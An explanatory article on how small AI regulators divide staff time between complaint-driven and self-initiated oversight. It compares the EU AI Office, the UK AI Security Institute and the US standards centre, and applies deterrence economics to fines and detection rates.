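# Reactive and proactive oversight by an AI regulator with few staff

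## What reactive and proactive oversight are

A public body that enforces rules on AI companies can learn of a violation from an outside report or by having its own staff look for one. Both take staff time, and a small body often has to choose. For example, an official with one free week might have time to investigate a job applicant's complaint that a firm's AI screening tool rejects everyone over fifty, or to test a newly released AI model that nobody has complained about, but not both. The complaint comes with a named firm, an alleged harm and a person waiting for a reply. The model may well be harmless, in which case the week would produce little beyond a clean test result, or it may have a fault that no customer could notice.

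Taking up the complaint would be reactive oversight, which starts because someone outside the regulator reported a problem. Testing the model would be proactive oversight, which the regulator chooses to start without a report about the firm. Older regulators make much the same distinction under other names. In the *Field Operations Manual* of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, "unprogrammed" inspections respond to alleged hazards at a specific worksite, while "programmed" inspections go to worksites that the agency picked by "objective or neutral selection criteria".

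| Activity | What it is | Usual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A report of an alleged violation by an affected person, a customer, a competitor or an organisation | Reactive |
| Insider tip | A report by someone who works for or with the firm, often anonymous | Reactive |
| Incident report | A report of a harmful or dangerous event that the firm itself has a duty to send | Reactive |
| Scheduled inspection | A check of a firm's conduct, records or premises, at a time the regulator planned in advance | Proactive |
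| Random inspection | The same check, at a firm the regulator drew by lot | Proactive |
| Sweep | A campaign of checks on many or all of the firms in one sector | Proactive |
| Model evaluation | A structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold | Proactive |

The last column gives the usual mode because the mode depends on what started the work, not on which tool the staff use. For example, an evaluation is reactive if the regulator tests a model because an engineer reported that its safeguards fail. Random selection is rarer in practice than the other entries, but OSHA uses it. Its national office sends each local office a randomly selected list of active construction projects, with as many sites as the local office expects to inspect in the coming month.

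### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known account of this choice, McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), is about how the US Congress oversees the agencies to which it has delegated power. It describes two methods, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses its definitions. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, to find and remedy violations of its goals and to discourage others. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of violating those goals, and seek a remedy.

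The Congressional Research Service gives annual budget hearings as its example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm is Congress's 2014 investigation of long waiting times at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, which followed reports by news outlets and the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general. An inspector general's job includes audits, so a patrol by one body can serve as an alarm for another.

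McCubbins and Schwartz were answering scholars who saw how little patrolling Congress did and concluded that it had neglected its duty or lost control. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) summarises their reply that a lack of direct monitoring doesn't show a lack of control, because Congress can rely on interest groups to raise the alarm, and the prospect of an alarm keeps agencies partly in line. Congress can also make access easier for the groups it most wants to help.

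Alarms seemed to require fewer resources from Congress because others do the searching. They also often seemed more effective, because many private parties together can monitor more activity than a committee can, and a committee on patrol inevitably spends hours examining work where nothing is wrong. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, compiled by students, gives another reason: Congress often states its goals so vaguely that a violation is hard to recognise until someone complains of it.

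This was probably too neat a description of Congress. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite several later studies in which committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. The argument about resources still holds, but it depends on the quality of the alarms. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, define an alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that uses little or none of the overseer's resources, and describe ways such notices can be unreliable. One is bias. Students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones, so a professor who relies on complaints hears about only one kind of error. Another is crying wolf. If a judge dissents too readily in the hope that a higher court will step in, the higher court may stop paying attention.

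Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, treat the problem more generally. A legislator can learn what a bureaucrat is doing by watching, by asking the bureaucrat, or by hearing from a knowledgeable third party. Watching takes time, and the bureaucrat knows the most but may prefer not to tell. Hearing from a third party takes the legislator little effort, but the third party may have reasons to mislead. For a regulator overseeing a firm, the equivalent sources are inspections, incident reports, and complaints or tips. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the overseer can still learn from interested parties. A report deserves more belief when the sender gave something up to make it, when lying carries a penalty, or when the overseer knows that the sender shares its goals. An employee who risks a job to send a tip meets the first condition, while an anonymous competitor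 may meet none.

### From agencies to firms

The case for alarms does not fully apply when an agency is watching a firm, because this differs from Congress watching an agency. *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC* (Raustiala, 2004) is the most useful treatment of how the idea applies to enforcement. Its subject is an environmental agreement that the United States, Canada and Mexico signed alongside their free-trade treaty. The agreement allows any resident or group in the three countries to allege that one of the governments is failing to enforce its own environmental law.

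Raustiala thinks alarms suit that setting because people who fish on a river see the state of the water without setting out to monitor it, so many people already have the information. The violations also tend to be ongoing and easy to document. He compares police with fire brigades: police patrol because offenders can get away, whereas fires "do not run away or burn out without a trace". He hypothesizes that patrols deter most where violators can escape attention or hide the evidence. Alarms would do badly at policing a ban on chemical weapons, because few neighbours would know if a government was building them in secret.

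AI firms seem to fall on both sides of that line. When a chatbot gives customers false information about refunds, the customers have the transcript, so complaints should work tolerably well. But if a developer skips a required safety test, perhaps only a dozen employees know, and the regulator needs an insider to report it or has to look for itself.

The cost comparison changes as well. The Congressional Research Service points out that when Congress hears an alarm, it can work from expert analysis that others have already done. A regulator that means to penalise a firm usually has to establish the facts itself, to a standard that will survive a legal challenge. Raustiala notes that alarms take the cost of searching off the public budget, but the public body still pays to respond. For a body with few staff, responding may be the larger cost, so alarms can take up most of the year's staff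 time even if they cost little per violation found.

The point about vague goals is also weaker. When the law sets a precise duty, such as publishing a document or keeping a log, staff can check it without waiting for a complainant to tell them what went wrong. The old argument for alarms still partly applies when the duty is loose, such as a requirement for "appropriate" safeguards.

Reactive oversight also gives the people who make reports control over the agenda. The historical study *How the Public Became the Caller* traces how, over the twentieth century, the telephone and the call centre gradually moved the power to decide what American police attend to from officials to private callers. Raustiala sees the same danger in treaty alarms, which people with narrow interests can monopolise. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of violations. Canada drew more than fifteen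 times as many submissions per person as the United States, which Raustiala attributes to Americans having stronger remedies in their own courts and so less need to make submissions.

Incident reports don't fit neatly into the old scheme of patrols and fire alarms, because the firm being overseen is reporting on itself. Lupia and McCubbins count such self-reports as fire alarms, while Raustiala treats self-reporting as separate from both categories. For dividing staff hours, it makes more sense to call the resulting work reactive, because it begins when the report arrives, not on a date the regulator chooses.

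### Two distinctions that look similar

Who starts the work is a separate question from whether harm has already happened, though "proactive" is easily taken to mean "before anyone gets hurt". In a 2018 report on policing, the US National Academies used "proactive policing" for strategies that aim to prevent or reduce crime and that do not focus mainly on uncovering or responding to particular crimes. That definition is sensible for its purpose, but it combines the two questions.

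OSHA's inspection priorities show that reactive oversight can happen before harm. Imminent danger ranks first, deaths and catastrophes second, complaints and referrals third, and programmed inspections last. A worker's report that a trench is about to collapse triggers an unprogrammed inspection before anyone is hurt, just as a death in the trench would trigger one afterward. Proactive oversight can also happen after harm has begun. An inspector who picks a lender at random may find that its AI system has been unlawfully refusing loans for three years.

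Whether oversight is reactive or proactive also doesn't determine how harshly the regulator behaves. Raustiala's distinction concerns where the information comes from, and he insists that the response, whether help or sanctions, varies independently. For example, a regulator can respond to a complaint with a letter of advice or impose a fine after a random inspection. OSHA runs cooperative schemes alongside its enforcement. Employers admitted to its Voluntary Protection Programs for good safety management are exempt from programmed inspections, but OSHA can still carry out unprogrammed ones, such as those prompted by a complaint.

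### A sweep that began with one complaint

The official investigating the applicant's complaint about the screening tool might find the fault, suspect that rival products share it, and persuade the regulator to check all twenty firms that sell such tools. Would those checks be reactive or proactive?

By the definitions above, the check on the first firm is reactive and the other nineteen are proactive, even though a single complaint prompted them all. Nobody reported those nineteen firms, so no complainant is waiting for an answer about them, and the regulator could have stopped after the first. There is still a fair case for calling all twenty checks reactive, since none would have happened without the complaint. OSHA draws the line slightly differently. When a complaint brings an inspector to a building site where several employers work, OSHA classes inspections of employers the complaint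 did not concern as "unprogrammed related", which keeps them on the reactive side. It classes its campaigns against a hazard across a whole industry as programmed.

If each check takes 60 hours, the sweep takes 1,200 hours, of which 60 are reactive. A regulator that logged all 1,200 as complaint work would badly overstate how much of its time complainants control.

### Detection, deterrence and the limit on hours

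Both kinds of oversight can catch violations and discourage them. Detection probability is the chance that the regulator finds and proves a given violation. If it inspects 10 of 200 firms a year at random, and its inspectors prove half of the violations at the firms they visit, a violation that lasts the year has a 2.5% chance of being detected this way (5% times one half). Reports add to that chance, but through more steps. Someone has to notice the violation and report it, the report has to pass triage (a quick first assessment of which reports should get a full investigation), and investigators then have to prove the violation.

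Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it. General deterrence is the effect of enforcement on everyone else. If the regulator fines one seller of screening tools, specific deterrence may lead that seller to fix its product, and general deterrence may lead a rival that reads about the fine to fix its own. An inspection that finds nothing may still deter violations, as Raustiala observes of patrols, and so may the possibility that someone will sound an alarm. A count of violations found therefore understates, by an unknown amount, what either mode achieves.

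What forces the choice is a limit on hours:

hours on reports + hours on the regulator's own checks ≤ total staff hours

The first term includes triage and the reading and answering of reports that lead to no further action. The relation is "at most" because staff also write guidance, hold meetings and train.

An imagined regulator, the example body, has 36 staff who each work 1,500 hours a year, for a total of 54,000 hours. If reports take up 40,000 of those hours, at most 14,000 remain for inspections and model evaluations, or the working year of about nine people. The body does not fully control how many hours reports take, because outsiders choose how many to send. Unless it limits the time it spends on them, its own checks get whatever is left. OSHA ranks programmed inspections last, which would have the same result if local offices followed the ranking strictly, but the agency lets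 its managers depart from the order and commit a fixed percentage of resources to programmed campaigns.

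## How many staff AI oversight bodies have and how they use them

The example body has 36 staff, about as many as one unit of a real regulator, the EU AI Office. The European Commission set up the office in 2024 to implement the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products.

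Two other government bodies usually come up in the same discussions, but neither is a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department. Its US counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. National regulators in EU countries enforce the parts of the AI Act that the AI Office does not.

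| Body | Staff | Budget | Legal powers | Duty to take complaints | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, with 72 in the two enforcement units (July 2026) | €46.5 million (reported 2025) | Demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, fine (since August 2026) | Yes, for the AI systems it supervises | Supervising firms under the AI Act, writing guidance |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 (August 2025); over 100 technical staff (2026) | £66 million a year (2026) | None over AI firms | No | Testing models, safety research |
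| US CAISSI | Less than a third of the UK institute's (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | None over AI firms | No | Testing models under voluntary agreements |
| CNIL, France's data protection authority | Existing staff, shared with data protection work | Part of its general budget | Part of the AI Act, under a draft law of September 2025 | Yes | Data protection |
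| Other EU national authorities | Varies by country | Varies by country | The AI Act, for systems outside the AI Office's remit | Yes | Usually an older regulatory job |

### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from about 35 to 145, mostly because they count different groups of people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown, from a Commission official: 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had reported the figure of 36 that then spread through the press. That figure counts the unit that evaluates models, although the headline suggests it is the whole enforcement staff.

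That unit is presumably the safety team, and the difference of two could come from new arrivals or a different way of counting. Other counts of the safety team are slightly higher. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times put the number at about 40 in September.

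Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on it. That is about half of the 72 people in the two teams, so Touzet was probably counting one team or leaving out people who spend their time on other things. Many staff do have other work. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer in the regulation team, lists guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation as duties alongside investigations.

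Seventy-two people is a reasonable upper limit on the staff whose hours can be divided. At 1,500 hours each, they have 108,000 hours a year, twice the example body's total, before subtracting time spent on guidance. The other 73 staff mostly have different jobs. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes one unit that monitors investment, encourages the use of AI and supports building "AI factories".

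People have drawn opposite conclusions from roughly the same low headcount. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), on a Czech business site, treated the 36 officials as the control team for the entire EU, which leaves out the regulation team and every national authority. It predicted selective enforcement driven by complaints, with being reported as a firm's main short-term risk. Touzet argued that because the office has so few people, it should concentrate them on the handful of companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. A body with few staff can take either approach, and which one it ends up with depends more on whether the law requires it to answer reports.

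### Proposals for a larger staff

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, as many as its safety team has now. Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 jobs, mainly in the regulation and safety units, which also depend on that budget. The two figures probably overlap heavily, so adding them would count many posts twice. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reports that Parliament gave the budget its final approval in late November, with €300 million more than the Commission had requested. The extra money goes to areas such as research, energy and border management, and the overall total doesn't determine whether the AI Office gets its posts.

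If all 38 posts were funded and went to the two enforcement units, those units would have 110 people, but not all of them would test models or investigate firms. The advertisement seeks technology specialists to build and run model evaluations and look for infringements, and legal officers to work with them on cases. It also seeks operations specialists to track contacts with AI companies and chase missed deadlines, and paralegals to manage case files and review evidence. A body of 36 organised this way might have only 15 or 20 people who can evaluate a model.

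The best-known proposal comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030 because projected staffing and budgets look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, supports this assessment, noting that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that even fewer outside experts are qualified to evaluate them. The Commission team that enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against large online platforms had more people to draw on and years of experience from competition cases. Lawmakers were also about to give the AI Office more systems to supervise. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts later repeated the figure of 160 in an open letter.

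Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for more, at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. All these numbers are best read as informed guesses, because when Voss and Pour Demain made them, the office could not yet open a formal case against a model provider, and nobody could measure how many hours such a case takes. The office probably needs more people, but the evidence can't show whether it needs 110 or 160.

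### Why approved posts stay empty

Funded posts can stay empty. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 (Pour Demain's separate figure of 160 covers only supervisory staff). The office then had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. In July 2026 it had 145 staff.

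Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Recent advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Hiring also takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait.

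The Commission hires only EU citizens, which narrows the field further, and many European AI specialists have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. People who follow EU staffing also describe pressure to keep a balance among the 27 member states. The Commission encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries, but says it reserves no posts for them and recruits on merit. The legal officer job comes with a one-year contract, renewable up to a maximum of six years, with nine months of probation. So even a well-funded office could regularly lose its experienced investigators.

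### How the safety institutes began

The British institute avoided several of these problems. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Transformer reports that it began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that its founders freed it from much of normal civil service procedure. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

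Several senior people at the British institute came from companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, its co-founder and chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, gives the top salary below senior leadership as £145,000 (about $195,000). That is well above the AI Office's range, although many recruits gave up far higher pay. The AI Office also hired one of its safety specialists from the British institute, and at least two of the office's staff moved the other way in 2025.

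By August 2025 the AI Security Institute employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure most likely covers only technical staff, because the institute counts over 100 technical staff on its website and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The institute now receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which a comparison of budgets would leave out.

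The US institute started under President Biden with less money, and it too recruited from industry. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The number of separate models may be lower, since one model can go through several evaluations. This is still a substantial amount of work for an institute with a budget of around $10 million.

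### Free to choose their own work

Both institutes began with almost entirely proactive work, for three connected reasons. First, companies voluntarily gave them access to models before release, so staff could plan tests in advance. In the US, developers often reduced or removed the safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models were capable of. Second, neither institute could punish anyone or order a remedy, so people with grievances against AI companies had little reason to bring them there. Third, no law required the institutes to answer the public, so they could legally ignore the complaints they did receive.

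Their staff had to spend almost no time on reports, so nearly all the hours left after administration could go to testing and research on the subjects they considered most dangerous. The British institute's choices included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour. The Star describes four of the institute's experts spending a Tuesday trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, work that no complaint had prompted. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute published findings six days later. A regulator with a backlog of complaints would have struggled to free up staff that quickly.

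The drawback of this freedom is that companies can limit the access they grant. The AI Security Institute describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both may be partly true if companies explain some methods and withhold others. The institute can't require companies to share more. When it finds a weakness, it tells the company, which decides what to fix.

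Christoph lists the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models in order of severity. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model when the documents aren't enough, and require changes to a model or even its withdrawal from the market. A provider that breaks its obligations or refuses documents or access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. French Tech Journal's *La Machine 90 AI regulation gets real* reports that the office has already used the first power, sending formal requests for information to several model providers. An independent scientific panel also serves as a kind of fire alarm, since it can issue an alert about a serious risk, which gives the office grounds for an evaluation.

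### Expertise without authority

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US centre. If the comparison used a British figure of about 250 people, the US centre had fewer than 84. If it used about 100 technical staff, the centre had fewer than 34, which would make it slightly smaller than the example body.

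The funding ratio also depends on whether a loan to the US centre is counted. The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress, and the $10 million loan, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funds to about $15 million. The British institute's £66 million is worth roughly $88 million, nearly six times that total. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, leaves out the loan and puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

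The gap in influence is harder to measure. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. This suggests that the British institute has more influence, but it may understate the American work, some of which can be classified and would not appear in a company's public document. Decisions inside government provide stronger evidence. The US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department used export controls to take it offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which officials and advisers close to the president made among themselves.

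Neither the US centre nor the British institute has regulatory powers, so a lack of legal authority can't explain the difference between them. Money, staff and political standing probably explain some of it. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and the British institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The influence of a body without legal authority depends on whether people in power want its advice, and that can change in weeks.

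In April the White House removed the US centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The ban may not have covered everything, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politics alter the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

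In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise raising the centre's funding to $20 million, and a more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't by itself oblige any company to hand over a model. Under the more ambitious draft, the centre would license independent auditors and companies would have to hire one, but they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

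### Regulators that inherit complaints

A regulator that adds AI to its existing duties starts from a very different position. France's draft law of September 2025 would divide enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators and give the CNIL a prominent role (Bertuzzi, 2025, *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law*). The CNIL's responsibilities would include high-risk systems used in employment (Mondaq, *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities*). Under this plan, a job applicant who suspects that an AI screening tool rejects everyone over fifty would probably complain to the CNIL.

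Unlike the safety institutes, the CNIL has legal powers and staff who know how to build a case that survives a challenge. However, EU data protection law already requires it to handle complaints from individuals, and the AI Act also lets people complain to national authorities. Its staff would have to divide their time between complaints about AI and complaints about other matters, such as marketing emails and security cameras. If an official spent a month testing a screening tool that nobody had complained about, people who had complained about something else would wait longer for an answer.

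The AI Office is moving partway towards the same position, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, extends its supervision from models to many finished products. These include AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those used by border control authorities and financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

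The Commission argues for this centralisation in the financial statement attached to its proposal, which the Council of the EU published. It says companies would deal with one regulator, decisions would be more consistent, and national authorities that struggle to hire specialists would have less to do. The work would move to the AI Office, whose new tasks would include checking documentation and source code, supervising tests in real conditions, dealing with serious incidents, imposing penalties and "dealing with complaints of non-compliance". In 2027 the Commission hopes to hire staff including operations specialists, whose duties would include "triaging incoming communications".

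## How detection and penalties deter, and when to monitor or investigate

A firm that is thinking about breaking a rule has to guess how likely a violation is to end in a fine, and that depends partly on how staff at the AI Office triage complaints. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person offends if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere.

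Take a firm that cares only about money. If it breaks a rule, it keeps the gain, which is often just a cost it avoided, and with some probability it pays a fine. Its expected profit from the violation is the gain minus the fine times the probability of paying it. So the firm complies when

detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from violating

The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. If skipping some safety tests would save this provider €30 million, a 5% probability of detection is enough to make it comply (30 divided by 600). Deterring a violation worth €150 million requires a 25% probability of detection.

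Those figures assume the regulator imposes the full fine. If the provider expects to pay only half the cap, the required probabilities double to 10% and 50%. For comparison, random inspections with a detection probability of 2.5% would deter this provider only from violations worth up to €15 million.

Below a turnover of €500 million, the cap stays at €15 million. That is a heavy fine for a start-up, but a start-up with €20 million to gain would profit even if the regulator fined it every time. This calculation does not yet apply to some models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

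### Why rare checks and huge fines are not enough

For a firm that cares only about money, a 25% chance of a €600 million fine deters as much as a 2.5% chance of a €6 billion fine. The second option needs far fewer inspectors, and a fine only transfers money between parties. Becker concluded that society could save money by making detection very rare and fines very large.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out the argument formally in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. If the probability of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability. If the state can choose both, it should set the fine as high as the offender can pay and lower the probability of detection accordingly. They would let some violations happen, because they count society as better off when a firm's gain exceeds the harm. Legislators who ban a practice presumably don't count the firm's gain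 as a benefit, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would call for stronger deterrence.

Hardly any regulator works this way. Garoupa's (1997) survey, *The Theory of Optimal Law Enforcement*, describes much of the later research as an attempt to show why Becker's result may not hold. For an AI regulator, the most obvious reason is the cap on fines. Once the fine reaches €600 million, the regulator can increase deterrence only by detecting more violations.

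The firm may also be unable to pay a fine imposed after harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A regulator could fine the company $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank at all. The two fines deter equally if enforcement is certain and the company can pay either one, but it may have $1 million and not $10 million.

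This matters when the possible harm is larger than any fine. Suppose that skipping a safety test creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will use a model to cause €50 billion of damage. If the regulator waits for the damage, any fine within the cap will be far smaller than the harm. If it penalises the skipped test instead, it can base the fine on the expected harm of €50 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the right fine is €500 million, which is within the large provider's cap. However, the regulator then has to find the skipped test before anything has gone wrong. It also has to estimate the risk, and nobody can say with confidence whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

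Courts and officials can also reduce penalties. Becker notes, as do Polinsky and Shavell, that judges or juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is severe, so a higher fine can lower the chance of proving a violation. Severe penalties may also lead offenders to try harder to hide what they did. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged only 33% of the harm the corporations caused, although the estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

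The AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and it may turn to its formal powers if they don't resolve its concerns. Dialogues are a sensible way to save staff hours and fix problems quickly, but they weaken deterrence. If four out of five violations the office finds end in a dialogue and a correction instead of a fine, a 5% detection probability gives only a 1% chance of a fine. At that rate, even the maximum fine would deter the large provider only from violations worth up to €6 million.

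Another objection is that if every violation carries the maximum fine, a firm already committing a minor violation has no incentive to avoid more serious ones. Economists call this missing incentive marginal deterrence. For example, a developer that files its documents late should still face a larger penalty for falsifying them.

An offender's attitude to risk determines whether a higher probability of punishment deters them more than a proportionally higher fine. Becker reports that people with judicial experience tend to think certainty matters more, and early estimates for seven serious crimes supported this view. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. Applying estimates for crimes such as burglary to AI companies would be unwise.

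### When to monitor and when to investigate

A regulator can raise the probability of detection either by looking for violations or by following up reports. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) compares monitoring, which is roughly proactive oversight, with investigation, which is roughly reactive oversight. Its model is the closest to the choice that a small AI regulator faces.

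In the model, offences range from minor to severe. The regulator cannot match its monitoring to the severity of an offence, because an inspector who visits a firm at random doesn't know beforehand how serious any violation will be. An investigation follows a report that gives some idea of the offence's severity, so the regulator can investigate a larger share of reports of severe offences than of minor ones. Fines can also vary with severity, up to a maximum.

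The regulator could rely on investigation if reports were good enough at every level of severity and investigation were cheap enough. Otherwise, it has to monitor. Mookherjee and Png conclude that it should then deter small offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates.

Raising a fine takes the regulator very little effort, while an investigation uses staff time. Raising the fine is therefore the easier way to deter an offence until the fine reaches its cap. After that, the regulator can increase deterrence only by raising the probability of detection. It can do this for grave offences alone by investigating them more, whereas extra monitoring would also use staff time to catch more trivial offences.

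The table below applies this reasoning to the provider with a turnover of €20 billion, using the gain from a violation as a stand-in for its severity. The calculations assume that monitoring detects 5% of all violations and that monitoring and investigation never detect the same one.

| Gain from violating | Fine | Detection needed | From monitoring | From investigating reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
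| €3 million | €60 million | 5% | 5% | None |
| €15 million | €300 million | 5% | 5% | None |
| €90 million | €600 million (the cap) | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| €150 million | €600 million (the cap) | 25% | 5% | 20% |

The table's last column holds only if outsiders report violations. Suppose they report half of all €150 million violations and investigators can prove 80% of the cases they take up. Investigating half of the reports then gives the 20% in the table (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

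Suppose that outsiders report only one such violation in ten. Investigating every report detects 8% of them, so monitoring has to detect another 17%. With no reports, monitoring has to detect the full 25%. It would also catch more small violations, so the regulator could lower the fines for those. At a monitoring rate of 17%, a fine of about €18 million is enough to deter a €3 million violation.

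This reversal is probably the most important result for an AI regulator, because some of the most serious violations, such as skipping a required safety test, are also among the least visible. Polinsky and Shavell make a related point about private lawsuits, which work well when victims know who injured them, as they do after a breach of contract. But an applicant rejected by a screening tool may never learn that the tool marked down everyone over fifty. Finding out how often people do report AI violations requires evidence from outside the model.

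One of the model's assumptions also fits AI badly, because a regulator can direct its monitoring at potential severity even if it can't observe actual severity. For example, it can test whether the few most capable AI systems help with biological weapons, and not test a restaurant's booking assistant. Monitoring is therefore more useful against grave violations than the model implies, if the regulator correctly guesses where they are.

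In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) study a regulator that monitors all acts at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them at different rates. They find that some very minor acts should be legal. A regulator usually can't rewrite the law, but it could announce that it won't pursue, say, a missing date on an otherwise complete document.

### When there are more violations than investigators

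*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) points out that the regulator in Mookherjee and Png's model can investigate as many cases as its policy requires. Real agencies can't quickly hire more staff when cases pile up, so each additional violator makes it less likely that the regulator will investigate any particular one.

In a hypothetical market, 50 sellers of AI screening tools could each save €5 million by breaking the same rule, and the fine is €15 million. A seller complies if its chance of a fine is at least one in three. The regulator has staff for ten investigations a year, and for simplicity it hears about every violation and proves every case it opens. If five sellers break the rule, it can investigate all five, and each loses €10 million overall. But if all 50 break it, each has a 20% chance of a fine and expects to pay €3 million, which is less than the €5 million it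 saves.

Both situations can persist because no seller wants to start violating when nearly everyone complies, or to stop when everyone violates. In this example, the regulator would need 17 investigations a year to make violating unprofitable when everyone does it. A regulator that falls behind on serious cases could therefore see more violations as well as slower decisions.

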